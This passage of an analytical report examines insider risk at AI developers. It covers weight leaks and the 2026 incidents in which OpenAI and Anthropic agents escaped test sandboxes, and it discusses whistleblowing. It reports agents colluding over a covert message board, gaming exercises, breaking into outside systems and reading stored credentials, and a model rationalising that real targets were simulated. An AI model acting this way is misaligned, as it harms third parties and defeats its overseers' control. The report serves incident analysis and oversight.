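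The uploader's evidence is weak. They say the name "numbat" appears in the source code that leaked in March 2026, but anyone who had read the code could have borrowed it. They also argue that the files are consistent with each other and that the design is what one would expect from Anthropic, though a skilled forger could arrange both. Hugging Face counted 6.8 trillion parameters, about half the claimed number. The discrepancy is inconclusive because the files use a format that can pack two numbers into each byte, and the site may have counted each pair as one.

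A better test would be to run the complete model and see whether it performs as a partly trained model of that size should. Few people could do this, because holding the weights alone would take about 85 specialised AI chips, by the uploader's estimate.

The uploader said that the files were a compressed copy made for Anthropic's evaluation team and that the original weights never left the training computers. If so, the thief took a working copy that staff had made for convenience, and such copies are a known weakness in protecting weights. But a well-informed hoaxer would invent just this kind of detail. Until someone tests the files or Anthropic confirms the theft, Numbat is an unproven claim and should not count as the first known case.

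### The limits of case reports

We cannot calculate a breach rate from these cases, because that would require knowing how many people had access and for how long. The senators had to ask Meta how many researchers it had approved, and Lindner could only guess at how many people could use Mythos. Dividing one breach by such a guess would also exaggerate the risk, because we would be choosing the company because it had a breach. Other developers may have shared models with thousands of people for years without trouble, which would not make the news.

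The cases also give a distorted picture of motives. Someone who leaks a model out of enthusiasm wants other people to have it, so the leak usually becomes public, while a spy tries to keep the theft secret. Suppose that contrarian insiders leak models 10 times and malicious insiders steal them 30 times. If nine in ten of the leaks become public but only one in ten of the thefts, we would hear of nine leaks and three thefts, even though thefts were three times as common. The absence of known spies from the table is therefore only weak evidence that curiosity and enthusiasm are the greater danger.

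Careless failures are probably undercounted too. An exposed database becomes news if a journalist finds it, but a company that finds its own mistake first can fix it quietly. Outsiders may never notice a test computer with the wrong network connection, or a request that someone approved without reading it properly.

Even in known cases, most accounts of motive come from people with an interest in how they look. Mistral had reason to present its leak as the act of an overenthusiastic fan, and the Discord group to describe itself as curious. No court or independent investigator appears to have tested either account.

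The column of missing controls needs similar caution, because after a failure we can always name a control that would have stopped it. To know how much that control reduces risk, we would have to compare companies that use it with companies that don't, including the many that have had no breach. The LLaMA and miqu leaks show that a recipient's promise can fail to prevent a leak, and the Mythos case shows that people can get around a carefully restricted release through a contractor's access, but these cases don't show how often either happens.

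## How staff handled warnings when models left their test environments

A developer can keep a model's weights and still lose control of what the model does. Staff usually test a new model in a sandbox, an isolated set of computers with little or no internet access. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet from their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Insiders had designed the sandboxes, set up the network connections and decided what to do when alarms went off, though none of them had leaked anything.

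In the largest incident, in July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of exercises that measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. Each copy of a model worked as an agent, using software tools to carry out its task by itself. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack, looking for ways to cheat on the exercises.

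### The warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's technical report, published in August, gives the fullest account of what staff knew. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. The agents had set up the board inside a service that supplied them with software, and used the board to ask each other for missing files. OpenAI does not name the team or say whom the team told or what the team did next.

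The model that later led the attack was in training while the agents had the board and internet access. OpenAI later found that agents probed their surroundings more often as one of its training runs went on, and that training had rewarded some of these attempts. If someone had fixed the problem in May, the model might not have learned this habit. An experiment in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) makes this plausible. Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed exercises that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model then tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, while the version without this training misbehaved less.

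On June 27, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity inside its research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test and recognised that the agents were using the software service as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Agents had taken administrator control of the service the day before, but the responders did not learn this until July 5.

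By then the agents' activity had overloaded the service and knocked it out. Responders took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the routes they had used and reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes the software. This was a competent response to an ordinary security flaw. However, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or realise why the agents' communication mattered. Other responders had identified the board eight days earlier, but the information had not reached those leaders.

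OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. Early the next day, agents got onto the internet again, this time through a previously unknown flaw. They broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's own data was safe. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents might be responsible until July 20.

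That discovery followed an alert at 12:03 UTC on July 19 about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

Stopping the test on June 27 might not have prevented the intrusion. The attack came from tests that OpenAI launched from July 7 onward, and the agents in them used a different flaw. Staff shut the service down on July 5, but this delayed the agents by only a few days. An earlier stop would have helped mainly if it had led someone to ask why the agents were cooperating and what they might try next. Resuming on July 7 therefore looks more harmful than continuing the test on June 27. By then OpenAI knew that agents had taken over one of its services, but it had dealt only with the flaws it knew about.

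OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

OpenAI's explanation is partly that the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its categories of safety and security incidents. In a statement published in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had historically treated misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend, "largely as a research question". This may be why the observation in May did not lead to a security response, though OpenAI has not said so. Its plan to clarify who may pause or end a test also suggests that staff had been unsure who could. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind a serious alert unless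 they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### Safeguards switched off for testing

OpenAI ran the ExploitGym agents without three protections because it wanted to measure the most that the models could do. It uses two of them in its products: classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests, and standing instructions to stay within bounds. The third, which it offers to customers, is a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen. With the classifiers on, a low score might only have meant that the classifiers had blocked the requests.

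After the incident, OpenAI tested what the missing protections would have done. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software from one of its products made the models more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside the exercise. The second model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked. These results come from the company's own tests on a known incident, so the protections might work less well in a new one.

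Switching off safeguards was reasonable for this kind of test, but it left OpenAI more dependent on the sandbox. If a sandbox fails in one test out of 100, and a second safeguard independently stops nine in ten of the resulting escapes, a model escapes in one test out of 1,000. Without the second safeguard, it escapes in one out of 100. Whoever approves such a test should therefore require stronger isolation or closer supervision than usual.

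OpenAI could have supervised the tests more closely without distorting the results. It already monitored the written reasoning of models that its staff used for coding, but had paid less attention to research tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. People had raised or received warnings weeks earlier, so better monitoring would have helped only if staff had handled the alert differently from the one on June 27.

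### The gap behind OpenAI's September pause

OpenAI announced tighter security for its sandboxes on August 18. On September 20, a research model that should have had no internet access sent queries to a public chatbot while working on a search task. Kahn (2026) writes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that this was the first such escape the company had reported since the changes. OpenAI attributed the escape to "a gap in our controls over network restrictions".

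Staff noticed this escape far sooner than the one in July. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The system should then have stopped the run automatically but did not, and someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later.

The person who acknowledged the alert may have assumed the automatic shutdown had worked. If so, this resembles the social shirking Sagan described among guards, except that the person relied on a machine rather than a colleague. Another possibility is that OpenAI had no quick way to stop the run manually. The published timings do not show which explanation is right.

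OpenAI ran the network, so it was responsible for the gap, but neither Kahn nor TechSpot identifies a person or team. Someone may have set a restriction incorrectly, or nobody may have thought to restrict that route. Having another person check the settings could catch the first kind of error but would probably miss the second.

OpenAI responded to the chatbot queries by pausing training, evaluations and any use of its most capable models with tools. Three months earlier, in June, staff had let a test continue after agents found a route through the company's network. Between the two incidents, the company's view of what such an alert could mean had changed much more than its staff or technology.

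### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The company later found a fourth. In each test, the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open, so Claude did not have to break out of the test environment.

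All four incidents took place in tests built by one outside partner, which Anthropic identified in its July account as the security company Irregular. Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" between the two companies and said that neither knew about the open connection. It has not said which company's staff configured the connection or what each company expected of the other. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Irregular was still running its own investigation. Careless insiders at Irregular, Anthropic or both therefore made the error.

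Both companies also missed chances to catch the mistake. Anthropic acknowledged that either could have checked the connections before testing, watched the tests as they ran or reviewed the records more thoroughly. It had generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards and admitted to "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration.

Checking a small sample of runs was unlikely to reveal the problem. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems. A random 1% sample of those runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six, and a 10% sample would have had a 47% chance. Testing whether the machines could reach the internet would have taken less effort and been much more reliable.

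The earliest of the first three incidents Anthropic found happened in April, about three months before staff noticed it. A fourth, from January, went unnoticed until August, when staff came across records that the first search had missed. Staff moved quickly once the review began on July 23. They stopped all cybersecurity tests that day and identified the first three incidents the next day.

| Case | What went wrong | Who was responsible | Time before staff noticed | Time to stop |
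|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Agents exploited unknown flaws in a shared service | OpenAI for the design, JFrog for the software flaws | 11 days | About 5.5 hours after the alert |
| OpenAI, September | Network restrictions had a gap | OpenAI; no person or team identified | Less than 20 minutes | About 2.5 hours after staff noticed |
| Anthropic, January onward | An internet connection was open by mistake | Irregular, Anthropic or both | About 3 to 7 months | The runs had already ended |

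### Whether staff were the weak point

In *Human error: models and management* (2000), the psychologist James Reason described two ways to explain accidents. One is to look for someone who was careless or reckless, which he called the person approach. He preferred the system approach, which is to examine the conditions in which people worked. He compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese and argued that an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are active failures, or mistakes by the people operating the system, and others are latent conditions, or weaknesses that designers and managers created earlier.

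In the Hugging Face incident, the advice on June 27 and the decision to resume on July 7 were the main active failures, if they were failures at all. There were more latent conditions than active failures. Many agents shared credentials, the normal safeguards were off, and staff had no clear rule on when to stop a test. Some of the exercises also appear to have been impossible. Of the 898 exercises, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. Without them, the agents might have had much less reason to cheat.

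People still had chances to stop this chain of events. Responders understood much of what was happening on June 27, and on July 5 they found that agents had taken control of a service, which any security team would consider a serious breach. Senior managers may have had an even earlier chance. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives that staff were not properly monitoring new models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, wants OpenAI to replace its management.

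If that report is accurate, the employees noticed the danger and the people with authority overruled them. An executive who refuses extra monitoring to meet a deadline is also an insider, and haste can make them careless. Blaming the on-call engineer would overlook the executive's role.

The main objection to blaming anyone is hindsight. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of historical events with several possible outcomes. Those who were told which outcome had occurred judged it more likely than those who were not, and were largely unaware that knowing the answer had influenced them. Anyone reading OpenAI's timeline today has the same problem. The June alert is easy to notice because the timeline contains only events that turned out to matter.

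OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts its staff received or how many were harmless, and we would need both numbers to judge the June decision fairly. Letting the test run was an ordinary judgement that went wrong if the on-call team saw dozens of strange but harmless alerts each month, but it is harder to defend if such alerts were rare. In a related case at Anthropic, automated monitors flagged some training exercises as flawed, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed the warnings as false alarms. At the time, Anthropic's staff were producing new exercises faster than its systems could vet them.

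Even a doubtful alert can justify a pause if pausing costs much less than a breach. If stopping a test would cost $100,000 in delays and a breach would cost $20 million, stopping is worthwhile whenever it reduces the chance of a breach by more than half a percentage point. The person on call may still hesitate, because colleagues will complain about the delay and nobody will notice a prevented breach. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule helps by making a pause the default, so one engineer no longer has to argue for it.

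The decision to resume on July 7 is harder to excuse as a mistake that was clear only in hindsight. By then, OpenAI's staff knew the agents could do damage, because they had just cleaned up after them. The best defence of the decision is that staff had closed every route they knew of, and that OpenAI considers this the first known case of agents attacking others as a group without permission. A security team that had dealt only with human attackers would not expect the next test to produce new agents with the same aim.

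The models' behaviour mattered too. In Anthropic's incidents, four models encountered much the same human error but did not all respond the same way. An internal research model stopped its attack when it realised that its target was real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 persuaded itself that the internet was a simulation, then uploaded malicious software to a public site.

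Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, but later concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. When researchers replayed part of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked until the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulation of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The research model's restraint may have been luck, because it usually continued when researchers reran it.

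The harm therefore required a mistake in the network settings, but that mistake did not determine how much harm followed. Anthropic says none of the four incidents would have happened if the sandboxes had been isolated as intended.

Models can also cause trouble when the settings are as the testers intended. In a separate test, the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave an OpenAI model internet access, and the model took two kinds of unauthorised action. According to OpenAI, the institute named unclear instructions about how to use the internet as a possible contributing cause. A clearer description of what the model was allowed to do might have helped.

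The three main cases only partly support the claim that insiders are the weak point. The claim fits Anthropic's tests best, because someone left a connection open and several people failed to check it. In OpenAI's July incident, staff did not let the agents out, but they missed chances to limit what followed, largely because different people held the information and the authority. The September case involved an unexplained gap and a failed shutdown. A network check before each test and a clear duty to stop would have made a difference, but vetting would not have, because nobody in these accounts acted for money or out of conviction.

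### What company-controlled investigations can establish

Almost all public information about these decisions comes from the companies that made them. Their reports are fairly reliable on matters that computers record, such as when an alert went off or when staff stopped a run. Admissions against a company's interest are also credible, such as OpenAI's disclosure that staff let the June test continue.

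The reports are much weaker on why people acted as they did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI had included no employee's reasoning. We know what the on-call staff advised but not what they believed, whether they felt pressure to keep testing, or whether they had the authority to stop, so outsiders can't tell whether an individual made a mistake or a reasonable decision under a bad rule. Anthropic says its own account follows the practice of a blameless postmortem, which looks for causes without assigning fault. This can encourage staff to speak openly, but it leaves the public unsure who opened the connection.

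Outside investigators did not provide the missing information. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI limited them to the period from June 26 to July 13, which excluded the observation in May. Their task was to study the agents' behaviour, so they did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or check the claims in its report. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from what they published, though METR said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions other than what they noted.

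In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) objected that OpenAI had chosen the investigators and decided what they saw, despite having a financial interest in the result. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, but its staff acknowledged worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They said this influenced some of their judgement calls, although they stood by their conclusions. In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Forlini (2026) reported that OpenAI later dismissed safety staff who had been involved in its inquiry.

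A company can also leave out whole episodes. In September, outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on a neglected German wiki. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI still did not say what it had known or when. The list of early warnings in OpenAI's August report may therefore be incomplete.

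Anthropic's agreement with METR for its own incidents is broader. It gives METR an extendable eight weeks and access to records from outside the period of the incidents. Employees may also share confidential information, so METR could ask them who was responsible for the open connection and why nobody checked it. But Anthropic could have refused this agreement, and a government investigator does not need a company's consent. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI for evidence about the Hugging Face incident. Internal messages from June 27 and July 7 would be the best available evidence on whether staff misjudged the warnings or lacked the authority to act on them.

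## Staff who disagree: ideology, attachment to a model, and conscience

The staff who missed warnings in the test incidents of 2026 had no known objection to the controls they worked under. Other insiders object to a particular control or to what their company is building. Some believe AI should eventually take over from humanity, some grow attached to a model, and some conclude that their employer is endangering the public.

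### Ideology: accepting or welcoming a successor

A few people in AI argue openly that machines may rightly take humanity's place. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who later shared the Turing Award, said in his 2023 talk *AI Succession* that people should prepare for this rather than fear it. In 2025 Michael Druggan, an employee of Elon Musk's company xAI, appeared to take a similar position in an argument on the social network X. He left xAI soon afterwards, and Musk reportedly attributed this to philosophical disagreements.

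Nobody has publicly accused Druggan of copying a model, sharing a secret or bypassing a safeguard. His case suggests that a company may part with someone over an opinion, but it isn't evidence that the opinion leads to breaches. Nobody has publicly traced a leak of model weights to a belief in AI succession, either. Mistral attributed the miqu leak to enthusiasm, and nobody has established who leaked LLaMA.

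We also don't know how common such beliefs are. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers. Those asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, gave a median answer of 5%. But this was a forecast, and researchers who gave a high figure may dread the outcome. No published survey appears to have asked staff at the leading companies whether they would welcome it.

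The best recent evidence comes from unnamed sources. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported that many people at Anthropic think humans should let superintelligent AI make some decisions for them. More exactly, Mills wrote that a consensus had formed "among some employees", which could mean a dozen people or half the company. Dean Ball, who works for OpenAI, told Mills that the view was extremely common in AI safety circles, but that people who hold it do not always think it is good, so he was partly describing a prediction.

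Handing some decisions to AI is also a much milder idea than succession. A person can want AI to drive cars or run power grids because it would save lives and still want people to keep the right to take those jobs back.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He opposes letting AI govern but thinks letting it complete a task such as designing a cancer drug is clearly desirable in many cases (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*).

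This distinction fits most of Amodei's earlier remarks, such as his February statement that people would want to turn "life-critical" cases over to AI. It fits less well with his 2024 essay, in which he described a possible economy where AI systems distribute resources. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his previous remarks.

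Even an employee who believes in handing power to AI has no obvious reason to break a control. If they want society to make that choice openly, a leaked model would embarrass their cause. An employee with the opposite belief might be just as tempted to break one. Mills also reported that some employees at the top AI companies consider certain models too powerful ever to release, and such an employee might sabotage a launch.

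A company would gain little by screening for beliefs, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that 100 of its 2,000 employees favour AI succession, and that each of them has a 1% chance of causing a breach in a given year, ten times that of everyone else. The company should expect one breach a year from the 100 and 1.9 from the other 1,900. Removing the whole group would prevent about a third of the breaches, but 99 of the 100 would have done nothing wrong that year. If their beliefs make no difference to their behaviour, removing them would prevent only 5% of breaches.

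No evidence supports the tenfold difference, and the calculation assumes that people answer honestly. Once employees learn that they can lose their job over a belief, many will stop mentioning it, and the company will know less about its staff than before.

### Attachment: Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

In autumn 2021, Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI group, began testing an unreleased conversational model called LaMDA for discriminatory or hateful language. He came to believe that LaMDA was sentient. In April 2022 he sent executives a document that made this case and included excerpts from his conversations with the model. Google looked into the claim and rejected it.

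Lemoine also took his concerns outside the company. The Washington Post reported that he spoke to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee about what he considered unethical conduct at Google. He invited the newspaper's reporter to talk to LaMDA. He told Wired that he had also brought a lawyer to his house to talk to LaMDA because it had asked for one.

Google put Lemoine on paid leave in early June for breaching confidentiality. Before he lost access, he wrote to about 200 colleagues, saying that LaMDA was sentient and asking them to take good care of it. On June 11 he published an edited transcript of his conversations. Google dismissed him in July, saying that it had reviewed LaMDA 11 times, that his claims were wholly unfounded, and that he had persistently violated its employment and data security policies.

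As far as anyone has reported, Lemoine did not copy the weights or connect LaMDA to anything new. The transcript gave readers an impression of an unreleased product but did not let them use it. Bringing outsiders to the model was closer to a containment failure, because it overrode Google's decision about who could use LaMDA. The Discord group that reached Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 also got past a limit on who could use a model. Lemoine's case did far less harm because LaMDA could only hold a conversation and he was present while the visitors used it.

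An attached insider differs from other contrarians because the model's own output can influence what they do. Lemoine said that LaMDA asked for a lawyer and that he found one. A more persuasive model could ask for something more dangerous, such as being copied to another computer. Least privilege would help, since a person whose job is to talk to a model does not need permission to copy it.

We cannot estimate from one engineer's behaviour in 2022 how often attachment to a model leads to a breach, but attachment itself is not rare. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in its chatbot in August 2025, so many users objected that the company brought the model back for paying customers. Those users were not insiders, but employees talk to the same models. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, which removes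 one reason for an attached employee to save a copy.

### Conscience: the dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Silicon UK noted that early reports did not establish what they had leaked. Aschenbrenner gave his side that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The press has reported much less about Izmailov.

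On October 1, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three more people: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. All three worked on AI safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face intrusion, and Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the outside group that studied it. The three published a joint letter on October 8.

| Person | OpenAI's account | The researcher's account | What remains unknown |
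|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner (2024) | He leaked information. His security warnings did not lead to his dismissal. | He sent a planning document to three outside researchers for comment, after removing sensitive details. OpenAI told him that his security memo to board members was a major reason. | Whether the document still contained secrets, and how much the memo counted |
| Korbak (2026) | He violated policies on sensitive information more than once. | OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he communicated with METR, which was his job. | Which messages or files OpenAI objected to |
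| Balesni (2026) | The same | OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety groups. He removed sensitive details and never shared intellectual property. | What he shared, and whether anyone had approved it |
| Wang (2026) | The same | OpenAI told her the reason was that she accessed an executive's email. It had given her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked. | Whether she opened the inbox after she stopped needing it, and why |

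Aschenbrenner argued in his memo that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. He said he gave it to colleagues and some company leaders, then to board members after a security incident, and that human resources gave him a warning for going to the board. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* (2024) added that Aschenbrenner had refused to sign a letter demanding that the board resign, and cautioned that this was only one side of the story. OpenAI later told the New York Times that it appreciated his concerns but disagreed with many of his claims about its work.

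OpenAI has been vaguer about the 2026 dismissals. It said they "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026), but did not say what the three researchers had done. Riley's *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that they had allegedly given confidential material to an outside safety organisation. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR when it spoke to Forlini, but it told NPR (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026) that the mishandling "went beyond" work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that this work was part of the complaint.

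A company may have good reasons to keep such details from the public, including its former employees' privacy and the possibility of a lawsuit, but those reasons do not explain withholding the details from the employees themselves. Korbak said nobody gave him anything in writing or told him which communications were at fault.

The timing looks suspicious because OpenAI dismissed the three just after the New York Times reported that the company's executives had brushed aside staff warnings about weak oversight of testing. Outside access was already contentious, since Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) had written to the company on September 9 about reports that it may have limited METR's audit. But safety researchers also handle sensitive information and talk to outsiders more than most employees, so they have more chances to break the rules on both. We would expect even a company that treated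 critics fairly to dismiss some safety researchers for breaking those rules.

Wang's case depends on a fact that OpenAI could probably check in its computer logs. If, as she says, the company left her with access she had asked to lose, it failed to apply least privilege. The access would then be OpenAI's mistake, but that would not excuse reading someone's email without a work reason.

OpenAI has not publicly accused any of the four of taking model weights or giving anyone unauthorised use of a model. From what is public, these disputes are about confidentiality and trust, and containment did not fail.

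### Lawful ways to object

Raising a concern internally is usually the quickest route and exposes no secrets, but it works only if someone with authority listens. In the months before the Hugging Face intrusion, two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring, to no effect. Bypassing a manager can also be risky, if Aschenbrenner's account of his warning is accurate.

An open letter lets employees apply public pressure without disclosing anything confidential. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop punishing criticism about risks, to create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent organisations, and to let staff speak publicly as long as they protected trade secrets (VentureBeat, *More OpenAI researchers slam company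 on safety*). They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed" (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024).

More than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 calling for slower development. Pressure from employees appears to have had some effect. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president dropped plans to give another $25 million to a political group that some researchers had criticised, and that staff say they helped make the company more willing to accept regulation. OpenAI says its policy positions mainly reflect how quickly its technology is advancing.

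Curi attributed this influence to scarcity. A few researchers are so hard to replace that companies pay them up to hundreds of millions of dollars. A contractor who tests models for an outside supplier lacks that leverage but may be just as likely to notice a problem.

Resignation makes a warning more credible because the person gives something up. Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that the companies were "gambling with our lives". Several colleagues who stayed at Anthropic endorsed his concerns. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that within days Amodei called for the industry to slow down, though we cannot tell whether Coxon's resignation influenced him. Someone who resigns also loses access, so they cannot check whether the company fixes the problem.

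Resigning can be expensive too. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), the law offered him little protection.

California later passed SB 53, which protects some disclosures. Since January 2026, it has barred developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety incidents. These employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law's safety requirements or that its activities create a specific and substantial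 danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and regularly update anyone who uses it.

Sayidali and colleagues criticised the catastrophic threshold because it requires a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An employee who foresaw the Hugging Face intrusion might have struggled to show that it could do that much harm. They would have had a better case if the company had also broken its published safety commitments, which SB 53 requires large developers to follow.

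SB 53 also does not cover contractors, and its list of recipients for disclosures does not include journalists or private evaluators. The law may therefore not have protected Korbak and Balesni for anything they told METR, even if METR was better placed than any government office to understand what they said.

The attorney general can at least act on a report. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face intrusion. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public material and a few dozen redacted communications, and that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, but if they are accurate, even a regulator with legal powers may need insiders to explain what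 to ask for.

As of August 2026, Congress had passed no whistleblower law specifically for AI workers. Sayidali and colleagues explained that federal law generally protects private employees only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most AI safety warnings fall outside those categories. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report a substantial and specific danger even if no law has been broken. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill with nearly identical protections, extended to contractors.

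Some general federal laws already protect whistleblowers. Since 2016, a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law, has been immune from trade-secret liability. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud against shareholders. Anthropic went public in November 2026, so its staff should now have that protection if, for example, they report that the company lied to investors about its security. Neither law covers a warning about a danger that breaks no law.

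### Telling a whistleblower from a leaker

A useful rule is that a whistleblower discloses only what the recipient needs to judge a danger or wrongdoing, chooses a recipient who can act on it, and tries closer channels first unless there is a good reason to skip them. This distinguishes whistleblowers from leakers better than motive does, since either can be sincere or hold a grudge.

Disclosing model weights, passwords or instructions for defeating a safeguard to anyone outside the company always fails this test, because it gives the recipient the means to cause harm. A regulator can judge a complaint about weak security without having the file that the security protects.

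| Act | What the person shared | Recipient | Earlier steps | Result under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posting LLaMA (2023) | The weights | Everyone | None known | Leak |
| Lemoine's complaints (2022) | His concerns and some conversations | Executives; a congressional committee | He used internal channels | Whistleblowing, despite a weak claim |
| Lemoine's visitors (2022) | Use of an unreleased model | A lawyer and a reporter | He had complained internally | Breach of a control |
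| Aschenbrenner's memo | Weaknesses in security | Company leaders, then board members | He told company leaders first | Whistleblowing |
| Aschenbrenner's planning document | Ideas about safety | Three outside researchers | None; he wanted comments | Not whistleblowing; possibly a breach of confidentiality |
| Coxon's resignation (2026) | Criticism, with no known secrets | The public | Unknown | Ordinary free speech |
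| Korbak's contact with METR (2026) | Unknown | Investigators whom OpenAI had invited | Unknown | Impossible to judge |

The rule classifies acts rather than people, so Lemoine and Aschenbrenner each appear twice. It applies whether or not the person is right. Few experts accepted Lemoine's claim about LaMDA, but an employee who takes a mistaken concern to executives does no harm, and the executives can reject it.

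The more widely a disclosure will spread, the more a person should try other channels first. SB 53 lets an employee go straight to the attorney general, which is reasonable because the office can investigate quietly. Publication is irreversible, so the unilateralist's curse is a reason to try other channels before going public. The European Union's whistleblower directive makes a similar distinction. It generally protects people who go public only if they have already reported to the authorities and that report has failed, with exceptions for imminent danger and for cases where reporting to the authorities would be risky or pointless.

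Disclosures to outside evaluators are the hardest to classify. METR, for example, can understand a technical warning but has no power to order a company to stop a test. It can act mainly by publishing or by telling people at the company who have that power. A written agreement that names approved evaluators and lists what staff may discuss with them would settle most disputes in advance. It would also help protect the company, since employees could check that a supposed evaluator is named in the agreement before telling it anything.

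### When a company labels its critics as insider threats

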